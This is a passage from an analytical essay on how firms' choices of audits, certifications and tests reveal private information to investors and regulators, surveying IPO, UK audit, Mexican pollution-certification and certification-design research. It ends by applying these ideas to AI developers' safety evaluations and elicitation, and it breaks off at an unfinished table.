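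Firth and Liau‐Tan (1998), in *Auditor Quality, Signalling, and the Valuation of Initial Public Offerings*, found both patterns again in Singapore. They also found that owners who hired a high-quality auditor could keep a smaller stake without lowering the company's valuation. The model predicts this if hiring such an auditor and retaining shares can substitute for each other as signals.

Later work casts doubt on that substitution. Using a larger sample, Wang and Iqbal (2006), in *Auditor choice, retained ownership, and earnings disclosure for IPO firms*, found that a reputable auditor and retained shares did not replace each other, and that owners of riskier companies tended to keep more shares. They estimated the choices both separately and jointly, because an owner may choose an auditor and decide how many shares to sell at the same time.

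Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Researchers cannot observe how uncertain a company's owner and investors were at the time of the sale, so they use proxies. Wang and Iqbal warn that the proxies used in this literature, including their own, may be poor. They also note that a large auditor with a reputation to protect may turn away unpredictable clients or charge them more. If such clients want good auditors but good auditors avoid them, the two effects can cancel out in the data, even if owners behave as the model predicts.

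The measure of rigour is also indirect, since most of these studies use the auditor's size. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, asked 17 members of audit committees, the directors who supervise a company's audit, to choose between pairs of audit teams 12 times each. The accuracy of a team's past opinions explained more of the variation in their choices than most other common features, including the partner's experience and regulatory record. The sample is tiny and the choices were hypothetical. The directors also had no bad news to hide, so the survey shows that accuracy can matter to people who select auditors, but it does not show that those with good news seek it most.

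#### Why a high share price is weak evidence

Investors could pay more for shares in a company with a large auditor without inferring anything from the company's choice of auditor. The auditor may have made the accounts more accurate or improved the company's controls. It may also have enough money to be worth suing if the accounts turn out to be wrong, which gives buyers of the shares a kind of insurance. Or the underwriter may have insisted on a large auditor, leaving the owner no real choice. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations mainly by comparing places and companies in which some of them should matter little.

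The largest comparison, *The Role of Big 4 Auditors in the Global Primary Market* (Khurana, Ni and Shi, 2017), covers 14,029 IPOs in 37 countries between 1995 and 2014. It measures underpricing, which is the rise in a share's price from the offer to the end of its first day of trading. Companies usually have to offer new shares at a discount because some investors know more than others. Well-informed investors buy heavily when the price is too low, which leaves the rest with more of the overpriced issues. Those less-informed investors stay away unless the average price is low enough to compensate them. A smaller discount therefore suggests that investors were less worried about what they did not know.

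Companies with a Big 4 auditor had 4.2% less underpricing on average, after allowing for other influences and for differences between countries, industries and years. The effect appeared only in countries where the law protects investors poorly.

This geographical pattern counts against the insurance explanation. If investors valued large auditors as targets for lawsuits, they should value them most where lawsuits are a real threat. Drawing on the model of Datar and colleagues, Khurana and colleagues instead argue that weak legal protection makes a company's value less certain, so a credible report is worth more.

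Because Big 4 clients may differ from other companies, Khurana and colleagues also matched them with similar companies that used other auditors, and found much the same result. Matching can only use characteristics that researchers can see, such as size, and it doesn't show whether the remaining difference comes from the auditor's work or from what investors inferred about the owner who hired the auditor. Khurana and colleagues favour the first explanation and argue that global reputation makes the Big 4 audit more carefully. But they acknowledge that Francis and Wang (2008) found Big 4 audits to be better only in countries with strong investor protection. If that is right, a Big 4 auditor's name helps most in countries where its audits are no better than those of other auditors.

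Lawsuits should also matter little in the Australian IPOs covered by *The association between audit quality, accounting disclosures and firm-specific risk* (2003), because expected litigation costs were relatively low at the time. Companies could choose whether to publish a profit forecast, and those that did were significantly more likely to hire a high-quality auditor. Hiring a better auditor is presumably a more useful signal when the owner provides a forecast for the auditor to vouch for.

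Any trade-off between the auditor and either risk or retained shares appeared only in smaller offerings and those with less prestigious underwriters. The auditor's role as a signal was also visible in valuations only in these offerings. A well-known underwriter may already reassure investors, so that the auditor adds little, or such underwriters may require every client to hire a good auditor, which would make the choice uninformative. Either way, how much investors can learn from the choice of a large auditor depends on who else is vouching for the company.

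The Australian study criticises "stylised" models, including that of Datar and colleagues, for leaving out how forecasts, underwriters, auditors and retained shares interact. When several signals are available, more than one stable pattern is possible. Companies in one market may use a forecast to convey what companies in another convey through their choice of auditor. A comparison of auditors alone can therefore find no signal even if investors are learning a great deal from other signals.

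### A market in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher can assign each company's value and uncertainty instead of estimating them. Mayhew, Schatzberg and Sevcik (2004), in *Examining the Role of Auditor Quality and Retained Ownership in IPO Markets*, used an experimental market to test the model of Datar and colleagues. Participants played entrepreneurs who chose an auditor and decided how much of their company to keep.

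In the baseline markets, computers played the investors and auditors and set prices according to the model. Entrepreneurs behaved as predicted, keeping shares to show that a company was valuable and turning to high-quality auditors as its risk increased. When people replaced the computer investors, entrepreneurs with valuable companies moved towards hiring high-quality auditors whatever the risk, contrary to the prediction.

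This behaviour is also an equilibrium of the game, so the participants had not made a mistake. If investors read a good auditor as a sign of value, owners of valuable companies have good reason to hire one. The outcome is closer to Titman and Trueman's prediction than to that of Datar and colleagues. The participants seem to have settled on a simple convention of judging quality by one visible choice, instead of one in which investors combine two signals and adjust for risk.

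Mayhew and colleagues conclude that the model describes real behaviour poorly and that this may explain the mixed results from stock exchanges. Unusually, the researchers knew the true value of every company in their experiment, so they could see that good auditors were associated with valuable companies. The baseline result shows that entrepreneurs could reach the more complicated equilibrium when the other side responded consistently, as an agency with a published rule might.

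A laboratory market also excludes most of the rival explanations, because nobody can sue an auditor there and no underwriter recommends one. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it is little evidence of how strong the signal would be in a market where investors also had to consider lawsuits and underwriters' recommendations.

### British companies released from the audit

A change in British law made it easier to separate, outside the laboratory, what a company signals by choosing an audit from what the audit itself does. In 2004, Britain raised the turnover below which a private company could go without an audit from £1 million to £5.6 million. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman study companies that had to have an audit in 2003 but could choose in 2004. Having an audit revealed nothing about a company while audits were compulsory,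 but once these companies could choose, keeping or dropping the audit could signal something about them.

The table combines their main findings with figures from Lennox's summary for accountants in Singapore, ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*.

| | Kept the audit | Dropped the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3,440 (67%) | 1,699 (33%) |
| Audited in 2003 | Yes | Yes |
| Audited in 2004 | Yes | No |
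| Credit rating in 2004 | Improved | Worsened |
| Average audit fee in 2003 | £5,680 | £4,270 |

The companies that kept the audit are the most informative because they had one in both years. Their ratings therefore cannot have improved because they started having an audit or gained an auditor to sue. An underwriter cannot explain the improvement either, since private companies of this kind have no underwriter for a share sale. The difference was that raters could now see that a company wanted an audit. The improvement remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for economic conditions and for changes in each company's size and performance.

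The companies that dropped the audit provide weaker evidence about signalling, because they revealed that they preferred not to have an audit at the same time as their accounts became less reliable.

The rule described earlier, that beliefs must average out, allows a rough comparison of the two effects. Twice as many companies kept the audit as dropped it. If ratings measured the chance of repayment and raters responded only to each company's choice, the average fall among companies that dropped the audit would be about twice the average rise among those that kept it. A fall larger than that would suggest that raters also marked companies down for having unaudited accounts.

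Judging by their audit fees, the two groups may already have differed when everyone had to be audited. Companies that later dropped the audit had been paying about a quarter less for it, and the difference remained highly significant after allowing for company size and the choice of audit firm. Lennox infers that these companies had been keeping the cost of an unwanted audit as low as possible. If a lower fee bought less work, they were already choosing a less rigorous test while audits were compulsory. But a company with simple accounts would also pay less and have less use for an audit, without being any less trustworthy.

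The companies may not have meant to signal anything. Earlier research suggests that managers of small British companies saw no connection between having an audit and their credit score. Some would have kept the audit to satisfy a bank, or because they wanted reliable figures themselves. Choosing an audit can still be evidence that a company will repay, if the companies that want reliable figures also tend to repay. It may even be stronger evidence while managers don't know that an audit improves their company's rating. Once they know, those running weaker companies have a new reason to keep one, and raters should read less into the choice.

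The study shows that raters drew the inference, but not that the inference was correct. A rating is an opinion about whether a company will pay its debts. To test that opinion, researchers would have to follow both groups for several years and compare how many companies failed, allowing for what raters already knew in 2003.

### Certificates and the firms that go without them

Voluntary certification resembles a voluntary audit, since a firm pays an outside body to confirm that it meets a standard. Firms that obtained their first certificate under ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, later performed better financially than comparable firms, though the timing and size of the gain depended on which firms served as the comparison. The certificate may have attracted customers by showing that a firm was already good, and preparing for it may also have improved the firm.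 As with voluntary audits, these two effects are hard to separate.

Foster and Gutierrez (2013), in *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, ask what a certificate reveals about the firms that do not get one, which is closer to a safety regulator's question. They study Mexico's Clean Industry Programme, in which a plant pays for an independent pollution audit by an auditor on the environmental regulator's list. A plant that meets the existing legal standards receives a certificate and is exempt from inspections for at least two years. The programme certified 2,568 plants between 1997 and 2007.

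Their model gives each plant three options. Let *C* be the cost of meeting the standards that is common to the plant's industry, which the regulator knows, and *d* the plant's own additional cost, which it does not. *P* is the chance of an inspection and *M* the fine for failing it. In the simpler version from an earlier draft, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (2009), the costs are:

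> comply without a certificate: *C* + *d*
>
> comply and get a certificate: α*C* + β*d*
>
> do not comply: *P* × *M*

α and β represent what the certificate adds or saves. The certificate brings easier credit, marketing benefits and freedom from inspections, but the plant has to pay for the audit and may have to replace old equipment. If α is below 1 and β above 1, the certificate attracts only the plants that can be clean cheaply. At other values in the model, plants with medium or even the highest costs certify, so data are needed to determine which case applies.

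Suppose *C* is 10, α is 0.8, β is 2, the fine is 60, and plants' own costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The regulator makes 25 inspections for every 100 plants, so the expected fine is 15. Before the programme, the quarter of plants with own costs below 5 comply. When certificates become available, the plants with own costs below 2 take one. These are 10% of all plants, and all of them were already complying.

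The regulator now has only 90 plants to cover. If it still makes 25 inspections, the chance of an inspection rises to 28% and the expected fine to 16.7, so plants with costs up to 6.7 comply. The share of plants that comply rises from 25% to 33%, entirely because of plants that never applied for a certificate. An evaluation that measured improvements only at certified plants would show no effect from the programme.

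Foster and Gutierrez cannot observe each plant's own cost, so they infer which plants certified from patterns across 160 industrial sectors. Plants took up more certificates in sectors that had been inspected more heavily before the programme, but inspectors found violations no more or less often in those sectors, either before or after it. If their model is right, these results together imply that the plants with the lowest costs were the ones that certified. Inspections also increased most in the sectors where they had already been frequent, as the model predicts, though this result is significant only at the 10% level.

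The study also tests whether investors react to certification. On the days when plants belonging to four listed Mexican companies received certificates, the companies' shares rose by about 0.8 percentage points more than usual, with no unusual movement on the days just before or after. A certificate might be good news because the plant no longer risks a fine or because customers like certified products, and the study cannot distinguish the two.

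Four companies are too few to settle the matter, even with 25 certificates among them. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The baker Grupo Bimbo received nine certificates in 2007, and at 0.8% each they would have added about 7% to the company's value.

Other Mexican data suggest that plants also seek certificates in response to pressure from regulators. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* (Blackman and Guerrero, 2012) examined some 59,000 facilities and found that regulators' fines encouraged plants to certify under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (2010) studied the Clean Industry Programme itself, using data on more than 100,000 facilities. A 2007 version of that paper reported that plants with past inspections or fines were more likely to join.

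These findings do not necessarily contradict Foster and Gutierrez. Their draft reconciles the two by suggesting that a fine may force a plant to clean up, after which a certificate costs it little more. The plant would then be a low-cost one by the time it applied, despite its record. A certificate could therefore mark either a plant that has always been clean or one that was recently caught, and checking the plant's record of fines would help a regulator tell which.

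### What happened after the choice

Prices and ratings reflect what other people believed about a firm. To check whether those people were right to draw conclusions from the firm's choice of test, researchers need later evidence of how the firm behaved, which few of these studies have.

The 2009 draft on Mexico used satellites to measure particles in the air, so its measurements did not rely on auditors or inspectors. Air was significantly cleaner in areas with certified plants. It was also cleaner around uncertified plants in sectors where many others had certified, as one would expect if inspectors had shifted their attention to them. But the satellites measured areas, not individual plants, and clean air near a certified plant does not show whether the plant was already clean when it applied or cleaned up to pass. The application itself would be a good sign only if the plant was already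 clean.

Later fines give a more direct check on ISO 14001. Among more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, recently fined plants were more likely to certify, and certified plants were then fined as often as similar plants without a certificate. Judging by the violations inspectors caught, a regulator would have been wrong to inspect certified plants less. ISO 14001 certifies a plant's system for managing its environmental effects, whereas the Clean Industry certificate requires the plant to meet the legal limits, so the poor result for ISO 14001 need not apply to Clean Industry.

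In a thesis on auditor appointments, Erinc (2021) looked back at the choices of companies already known to have been involved in misreporting their finances. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors in the United States, publishes deficiencies it finds in their work. Erinc used a text-based measure of how closely those deficiencies related to each company's misconduct, and found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the two were closely related.

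A company that is misreporting its revenue may not value an auditor found to be bad at checking revenue because, according to Erinc, the inspection draws attention to the area the company wants to hide. After the criticism, both the auditor and the regulator are likely to look harder at revenue the next year.

The firms in this sample dismissed their auditors when a published weakness was about to be corrected. An outsider could easily misread this as a search for a more rigorous auditor, since some honest companies will leave an auditor with a published weakness for that reason. An investor who knows only that a company has changed auditors cannot tell whether it wanted a more or less rigorous audit, but can compare the published deficiencies with the parts of the company's accounts that would be easiest to manipulate.

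## What rules let a regulator learn most from the choice?

When British law required the companies in the last section to have an audit, credit raters could learn nothing about a company from the fact that it had one. A safety regulator that makes a rigorous test compulsory has the same problem, because it gets a result for every firm but loses anything it could have learned from the firms' choices. The licence example shows how large that loss can be.

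### Three rules for the same test

In that example, 800 of 1,600 systems are safe, and the regulator wants to be at least 80% confident before it licenses one. The test passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and costs a firm 40% of the licence's value. The regulator could set any of these rules:

- Under a compulsory rule, every firm must take the test, and those that pass get a licence.
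- Under a voluntary rule, firms decide whether to take the test, and the regulator licenses whenever its belief is high enough.
- Under a binding rule, firms again decide, but the regulator has bound itself in advance to refuse every firm that fails.

The table compares the rules, using the equilibrium derived earlier for the voluntary rule. Spending on tests is in units of one licence's value. The last column is the number of safe licences minus four times the number of unsafe ones, the weighting implied by an 80% threshold.

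| Rule | Safe firms licensed | Unsafe firms licensed | Firms tested | Spending on tests | Regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 640 (80%) | 160 (20%) | 1,600 | 640 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 680 (85%) | 20 (2.5%) | 850 | 340 | 600 |
| Binding | 640 (80%) | 0 | 800 | 320 | 640 |

The compulsory rule is the most expensive and least effective. It makes 800 unsafe firms take a test that most of them would have avoided, and 160 of the 800 pass by luck. After a pass, the probability that a firm is safe is exactly at the regulator's threshold for approval, so the regulator does no better than if it had refused everyone.

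"Compulsory" here means that a firm cannot escape the test by withdrawing, as when a regulator orders tests of products already on sale. If only licence applicants have to take the test, an unsafe firm can avoid it by not applying. The rule then works like one of the other two, and the regulator learns from whether a firm applies.

The binding rule keeps out every unsafe firm, because none will pay 40% of the licence's value for a 20% chance of getting it. But 160 safe firms fail the test, and the regulator has to reject them even though it knows they are safe, since only safe firms took it. Licensing them would raise the regulator's net gain from 640 to 800, but if firms expected to be licensed even after failing, the unsafe ones would take the test too.

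A real agency would be under pressure to give in. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) describes this kind of pressure. Congress may investigate the FDA for leaving an unsafe drug on the market, while patient groups blame it for delaying a good one. In the paper's model, a regulator commits in advance to how much approval each amount of evidence will earn, and outsiders later judge it by what turned out to be right. If they also blame the regulator for the cost of the trials, its best rule gives some approval even to a firm that shows no evidence.

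Malladi also shows that firms with the same ratio of trial costs to benefits from approval supply the same evidence. Better products tend to have a lower ratio, but so do products that are cheap to test or easy to sell. A firm may therefore test heavily because it expects large sales, so a regulator cannot treat evidence as a simple measure of quality.

The regulator could do better by promising to license some of the firms that fail than by refusing them all. If it licensed 24% of them at random, an unsafe firm's total chance of a licence would be 39%, just too low to justify the cost of the test. Unsafe firms would stay away, and about 678 safe firms would get licences, almost as many as under the voluntary rule. An agency could hardly hold such a lottery openly, but it could let firms that fail pay to retake the test.

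With retests at full price, an unsafe firm expects to lose 20% of the licence's value on every attempt, so it never takes the test. A safe firm keeps trying until it passes, which takes 1.25 attempts on average and costs it half the licence's value. All 800 safe firms get licences, and no unsafe ones do. The regulator's promise is also easier to keep, because it is only making a safe firm wait. These results depend on the outcome of each attempt being independent of the earlier ones. A safe system with a harmless feature that always triggers a failure would never pass.

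### When tests are too cheap or too expensive

The ranking of the three rules changes with the price of the test. The table gives the regulator's net gain at four prices, without retests.

| Price of the test, as a share of the licence's value | Compulsory | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 90% | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| More than 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test is free, every firm takes it under all three rules, so the regulator licenses the same 640 safe firms and 160 unsafe ones each time.

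A regulator can avoid this by charging a fee. If the test costs almost nothing to run, a fee slightly above 20% of the licence's value keeps unsafe firms away under the binding rule. Safe firms still have to pay, but the money goes to the public instead of being spent on testing. A subsidy can attract unsafe firms and destroy the signal.

At a price of 90%, no firm takes the test under the binding rule, because even a safe firm has only an 80% chance of passing, and so none gets a licence. Firms still take the test under the voluntary rule because the regulator licenses more of the firms that fail as the price rises, reaching seven in eight at this price. The regulator still gains 600, but firms spend more than twice as much on tests as they did at a price of 40%.

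If the test costs more than the licence is worth to a firm, no firm takes it voluntarily. Only a compulsory test then leads to any licences, and probably only if the state pays for it. In this example, the regulator gains nothing on balance from those licences, because a pass raises its confidence exactly to the threshold for granting one. With a slightly better test or a slightly lower threshold, the compulsory rule would be the best of the three.

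A more common problem is that some safe firms can't pay for the test. If half of them can't raise the money, the voluntary rule produces 340 safe licences and 10 unsafe ones. Of the 1,175 firms that take no test, 400 are safe. The regulator can be only 34% confident that any one of these firms is safe, so it refuses them all, including the safe firms that lacked the cash. A loan that only licensed firms had to repay wouldn't help, because an unsafe firm would lose nothing by trying. The regulator needs some other way to tell a poor firm from a doubtful one before it offers help.

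### Who should ask for the test?

In the licence example, the firm requests the test and pays for it. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compare this arrangement with one in which the buyer, rather than the seller, can pay for certification. The two markets are otherwise the same. In each, the seller knows whether its product is good and sets a price, and an honest certifier can reveal the product's quality for a fee.

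Suppose that in their model a good product is worth £100 to a buyer and costs £50 to make, while a poor one is worth £20 and costs nothing to make, and that 300 of the 1,200 products are good. If buyers could not tell which products were good, they would pay at most the average value of £40, so the makers of good products could not cover their costs.

When sellers buy the certificates, they get one for each of the 300 good products and for no others. A buyer can therefore tell that a product without a certificate is poor, even though no one has examined it.

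When buyers decide whether to have a product examined, they learn nothing about its quality from the lack of an examination, because the decision was their own. They learn something from the seller's asking price, but not enough, because the makers of good products ask £60 and so do a third of the makers of poor ones. Half of the 600 products at that price are good. Buyers have two-thirds of them examined, just enough to leave the makers of poor products indifferent between asking £60 and honestly asking £20. Of the 200 products that buyers take unexamined at £60, 100 are poor.

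The certifier's pricing makes this worse. Buyers pay for an examination because they are in doubt, so the certifier earns most when doubt is greatest. In the example it charges £20, which leaves a buyer who sees the high price 50% confident. If the fee were £15, the buyer would be 75% confident. A certifier that sells its examinations to sellers has no incentive to keep buyers in doubt, and it also makes more profit, £12.50 for each product on the market instead of £6.67.

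A regulator that sends its own inspectors is in the buyer's position. A regulator can learn nothing about a plant from the mere fact that no inspector has visited it, but may learn a great deal if the plant doesn't ask for an available certificate. A regulator that wants to learn from the choice should therefore leave the decision to the firm.

Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier cannot be bribed, which is a strong assumption when the firm being tested is the customer. They argue that the risk of capture justifies making investors pay for credit ratings only if capture is much worse when issuers pay. That might be true of safety testing, but a regulator could choose the laboratory and still let the firm request and pay for the test.

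Stahl and Strausz also find an exception for subsidised inspection. If examinations cost buyers almost nothing, the makers of good products can ask close to £100, and buyers need to examine only 80% of those products, or 240 instead of 300, to stop other makers from asking the same. They suggest that this may justify having subsidised consumer organisations, such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, sell their findings to consumers. Public inspectors can rely on the same kind of threat, but they then learn less from firms' own choices.

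A seller may also choose among several certificates. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) study sellers who only partly know their own quality and a certifier that offers them a menu of certificates. Buyers see both the seller's choice and the result. Under the certifier's most profitable menu, sellers with different information make different choices, so the choice reveals everything the seller knows. But the certifier tests less thoroughly than it could.

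A hopeful seller benefits more from an informative certificate than a doubtful one does. If the certifier offers a rigorous test to doubtful sellers, hopeful ones are tempted to choose it, and the certifier has to lower their fees to stop them switching. In one worked example, the certifier's best menu contains no real test. Sellers buy the same empty certificate at different prices, and the price each one pays reveals how hopeful it is. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to gather new information, because private certifiers already have good reason to draw out what sellers know.

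### When the regulator runs the test itself

Even if the regulator does the testing, a firm can signal beforehand in other ways, such as by paying for an expensive safety programme. *Testing the sender* studies the equivalent problem in hiring, where a worker takes a costly action and the employer then decides how hard to test. Figueroa and Guadalupi measure the employer's effectiveness by the gap between its chance of hiring a well-suited worker and its chance of hiring a badly suited one. Effectiveness rises and then falls as the employer's initial opinion of the worker improves.

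Some invented figures for a licensing agency show why this matters.

| Agency's opinion of the firm before testing | What it does | Safe firms licensed | Unsafe firms licensed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Refuses almost everyone | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Middling | Tests hard | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Excellent | Waves most firms through | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

Raising the agency's opinion from poor to middling helps a safe firm by 85 percentage points and an unsafe one by only 9. The safe firm will therefore send a signal that the unsafe one would not find worthwhile. Raising the opinion from middling to excellent helps the safe firm by 9 points and the unsafe one by 80, so unsafe firms would copy any signal that safe firms sent. The 2020 working paper finds the same contrast under several different models of how the employer gathers information.

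An agency can partly control which of these cases it is in. If it inspects firms more closely after a good signal, the signal appeals mainly to firms with nothing to hide, whereas inspecting them less rewards the firms that most need to avoid scrutiny. Mexico's Clean Industry Programme exempted certified plants from inspections, so it depended heavily on the quality of the earlier audit.

The agency's own test can also change what firms choose to disclose. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), a receiver chooses a test, and the sender sees that choice before deciding what to disclose. The best test for the receiver includes some randomness in its results, because giving up some precision encourages disclosure. A receiver that cared only about the information in the test would choose one with no randomness.

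### Tests that the regulator does not see

All these rules become less reliable if a firm can test in private and show only the results it likes. For example, a firm could take the earlier test, which passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, run it up to three times with independent errors, and show a single pass. The next table gives the regulator's belief that the system is safe after seeing that pass, starting from 50% and assuming every firm tests.

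| What firms can do | Safe firms with a pass to show | Unsafe firms with a pass to show | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test once | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Half can run it once, half up to three times | 90% | 34% | 72% |
| Run it up to three times | 99% | 49% | 67% |

Allowing three runs cuts the likelihood ratio of a pass from 4 to about 2. In the middle row, even a firm that passed on its only run misses the 80% threshold, because it can't prove that it ran the test only once.

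Hidden repetition is most dangerous when a test is cheap compared with what a pass is worth. If each run costs 40% of the licence's value, an unsafe firm loses money on average every time it tries, in secret or not. If each run costs 10%, it gains on average from each attempt and will continue until it passes or runs out of chances.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, a January 2026 paper by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, examines a sender that commits to one public test and may then run more in private. At the start, the sender knows no more about the state than the receiver does, but it privately knows how many extra tests it can run. If the receiver also knows that number, the private tests do no damage. A sender known to have three extra tests can run three meaningless ones and show all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing.

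The damage comes from uncertainty about how many tests the firm ran. A regulator could sometimes remove that uncertainty without watching the firm, for example by issuing a fixed number of test samples and asking the firm to account for each.

The sender must also have something to gain from further testing. In the paper's main example, the receiver can take a low, middle or high action. In licensing, these might be a refusal, a provisional licence and a full licence. A firm with a provisional licence can run a perfect test in secret. If the result is good, the firm reports it and gets a full licence. If not, it says nothing and keeps the provisional one. A regulator that foresees this will doubt any provisional licensee that stays silent.

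By the same reasoning, a firm has no use for more tests if it has just won a full licence or a test has proved it unsafe. Hidden testing is a problem for firms in between, including any that fail an imperfect test and hope to pass another. If the regulator is uncertain enough about how many tests are possible, the firm is worse off in every equilibrium than if it could promise to run no more tests. Firms may therefore have their own reasons to want their testing monitored.

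### Which standard do sellers choose when failures stay hidden?

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who can choose a test in private and hide the result. The seller initially knows no more than the market does, so the choice of test reveals no private information about quality. Because tests sometimes produce no usable result, a seller with a bad result can hide it and claim to have none.

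DeMarzo and colleagues prove that a seller picks the test and disclosure policy that minimise the price the market would pay for the asset if the seller disclosed nothing. They call this the minimum principle. If the market expected any other test, the seller could secretly switch to one with a lower no-disclosure price, disclose the good results, and still collect the higher price the market had set for disclosing nothing.

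Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a test produces a usable result three times in four, and sellers can choose any pass mark for a pass/fail test. The minimum principle then gives a pass mark of 33. An asset with a pass sells for 67, and one without a pass sells for 33.

A more detailed report would not help the seller. Exact scores above 33 would raise the price of some passing assets and lower the price of others, but they would not change the seller's average price or the price an asset gets when its seller stays silent. If detailed tests are more expensive or less reliable, sellers will choose simple pass/fail ones. They still prefer accuracy near the pass mark, since it helps to separate a decent asset from those whose sellers stay silent.

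The pass mark of 33 is too low for prices to follow quality closely. An asset of quality 40 passes and sells for 67, although its quality is much closer to 33, the price of an asset whose seller stays silent. A regulator that wanted prices to match quality as closely as possible would set a minimum pass mark of about 58. Assets that pass would then sell for 79 and those whose sellers stay silent for 37, and certification would account for 46% of the variation in quality instead of 33%.

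Sellers would not choose this pass mark on their own. If buyers expected a pass mark of 58 and paid 37 when a seller reported no result, a seller could secretly take a test with a pass mark of 37 instead and raise its average price from 50 to about 52.

When testing is costly, but less so for some sellers than others, a slightly higher minimum standard has a second benefit. Buyers think less badly of a seller who reports no result, so fewer sellers pay for a test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the first small increase still leaves the market better informed, because the information gained from the higher standard outweighs the information lost from fewer tests.

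A brief extension of the model considers sellers who know something before they choose a test. In a separating equilibrium, sellers with bad news follow the minimum principle, while those with good news choose a test that is harder to pass. The pass mark then reveals what the seller knew, and requiring one standard for everybody would remove that information. The extension covers only separating equilibria, so it shows that such signalling is possible but not that it will occur in a market.

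### Why a less precise certificate can reveal more

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a monopolist certifier that charges a fee. Buyers cannot see whether a seller had its product tested, and the seller initially knows no more about the product than they do. The seller can keep the product instead of selling it, and a better product is worth more to a seller who keeps it.

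An invented example shows how precision can backfire. Of 300 products, 100 are worth £20 each to buyers, 100 are worth £40 each and 100 are worth £120 each. Each product is worth half as much to its seller, an average of £30. Testing costs the certifier a small amount.

With a fully precise test, the certifier sets its fee so that 270 sellers buy the test. The 90 who get a result of £20 hide it, and buyers cannot tell them apart from the 30 who never tested. Products without a certificate are worth £30 on average, so buyers pay £30 for them. The certifier wants some sellers to stay untested because a seller will pay more for a test if it can hide a bad result behind untested products. The 30 untested products include ten of the best, which buyers cannot recognise.

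If the regulator requires a coarser certificate that identifies the £120 products and puts all others in a single grade, products in the lower grade are worth £30 on average. An untested product is also worth £30 on average to its seller, so a seller who has not tested loses nothing by selling at that price, and the certifier no longer gains by leaving some sellers out. All 300 sellers buy the certificate, and buyers can identify all the best products. Buyers can no longer tell £40 products from £20 ones, but overall prices follow quality more closely than before.

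Asseyer and Weksler point to patterns consistent with this. Credit ratings use about 20 grades, and only about half of US municipal bonds have one. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances is much coarser and covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Both this model and that of DeMarzo and colleagues support merging mediocre results with bad ones. But a licensing regulator has to limit the merging, because a grade that covered both dangerous systems and those just above its threshold would be useless for deciding which to license, however many firms took the test.

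### What registration restores

Advance registration requires a firm to record a test's design before running it. The regulator then sees the choice of test before the result and knows how many results to expect. If a firm registers one test and passes it, the published pass rates apply again, and in the three-run example the regulator's belief rises from 67% back to 80%.

If a firm registers three tests but reports only one result, a pass, the regulator must decide how to interpret the two missing results. Its belief should be 20% if they were fails, but 80% if they are missing for reasons unrelated to their results. Registration lets the regulator see that results are missing, but it needs complete reporting to know what they were.

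*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a finding by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) that only 40.9% of clinical trials due to report results in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. When late reporting is this common, a missing result is weak evidence of a fail. A regulator can make it stronger evidence by refusing to consider any pass until the firm has reported every registered test, and by treating any result still missing after the deadline as a fail. Firms with good results then have a strong reason to report promptly, so a missing result suggests a fail, as in Milgrom's model.

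Registration may also stop too early. According to the same paper, drug companies do not pre-register trials they run after approval, and Merck delayed releasing post-approval trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

Registration also cannot show what a firm did before it registered. Suppose every firm runs a secret pilot and registers the same test only if the pilot goes well. Then 640 of the 800 safe firms and 160 of the 800 unsafe ones register. If the errors in the pilot and the registered test are independent, the registered test is still fair, and 512 safe firms and 32 unsafe ones pass it. The pilots make the decision to register more informative, and the regulator can be 94% confident that a firm that passes is safe.

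If the errors repeat, perhaps because the test always misses the same flaw, all 800 registered firms pass but only 80% of them are safe. A regulator that counted the registration and the pass as separate pieces of evidence would still believe that 94% are safe. It can guard against this by keeping part of the test secret until the day of the test, so that firms cannot rehearse it.

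## What do AI developers' choices of evaluation reveal?

AI developers can run most safety tests privately beforehand. They also control details of outside evaluations that have no counterpart in a drug trial: which version of a model evaluators receive, whether they may question the developer's staff and, in many cases, what they may publish. A regulator could learn something from these decisions about how risky a developer privately believes its system is, but only if developers with riskier systems have more to lose from a rigorous test.

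### What makes an AI evaluation rigorous

Most AI evaluations give a system questions or tasks and score what it does. Current systems use tools and work through many steps, so the score also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI calls this software the "harness" in its guidance on third-party evaluations, and notes that it can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A model with a poor harness or a small budget may fail at a dangerous task it could otherwise do. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full abilities "elicitation".

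Suppose 30% of models have a dangerous ability. Careless elicitation finds it in 30% of the models that have it, careful elicitation finds it in 90%, and neither produces false positives. If the evaluators find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 23% after careless elicitation and to 4% after careful elicitation. The number of attempts matters in the same way. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a more than 99% chance in a hundred.

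The table lists the main choices that determine how rigorous an evaluation is, and how much of each an outsider can see.

| Choice | Searching option | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
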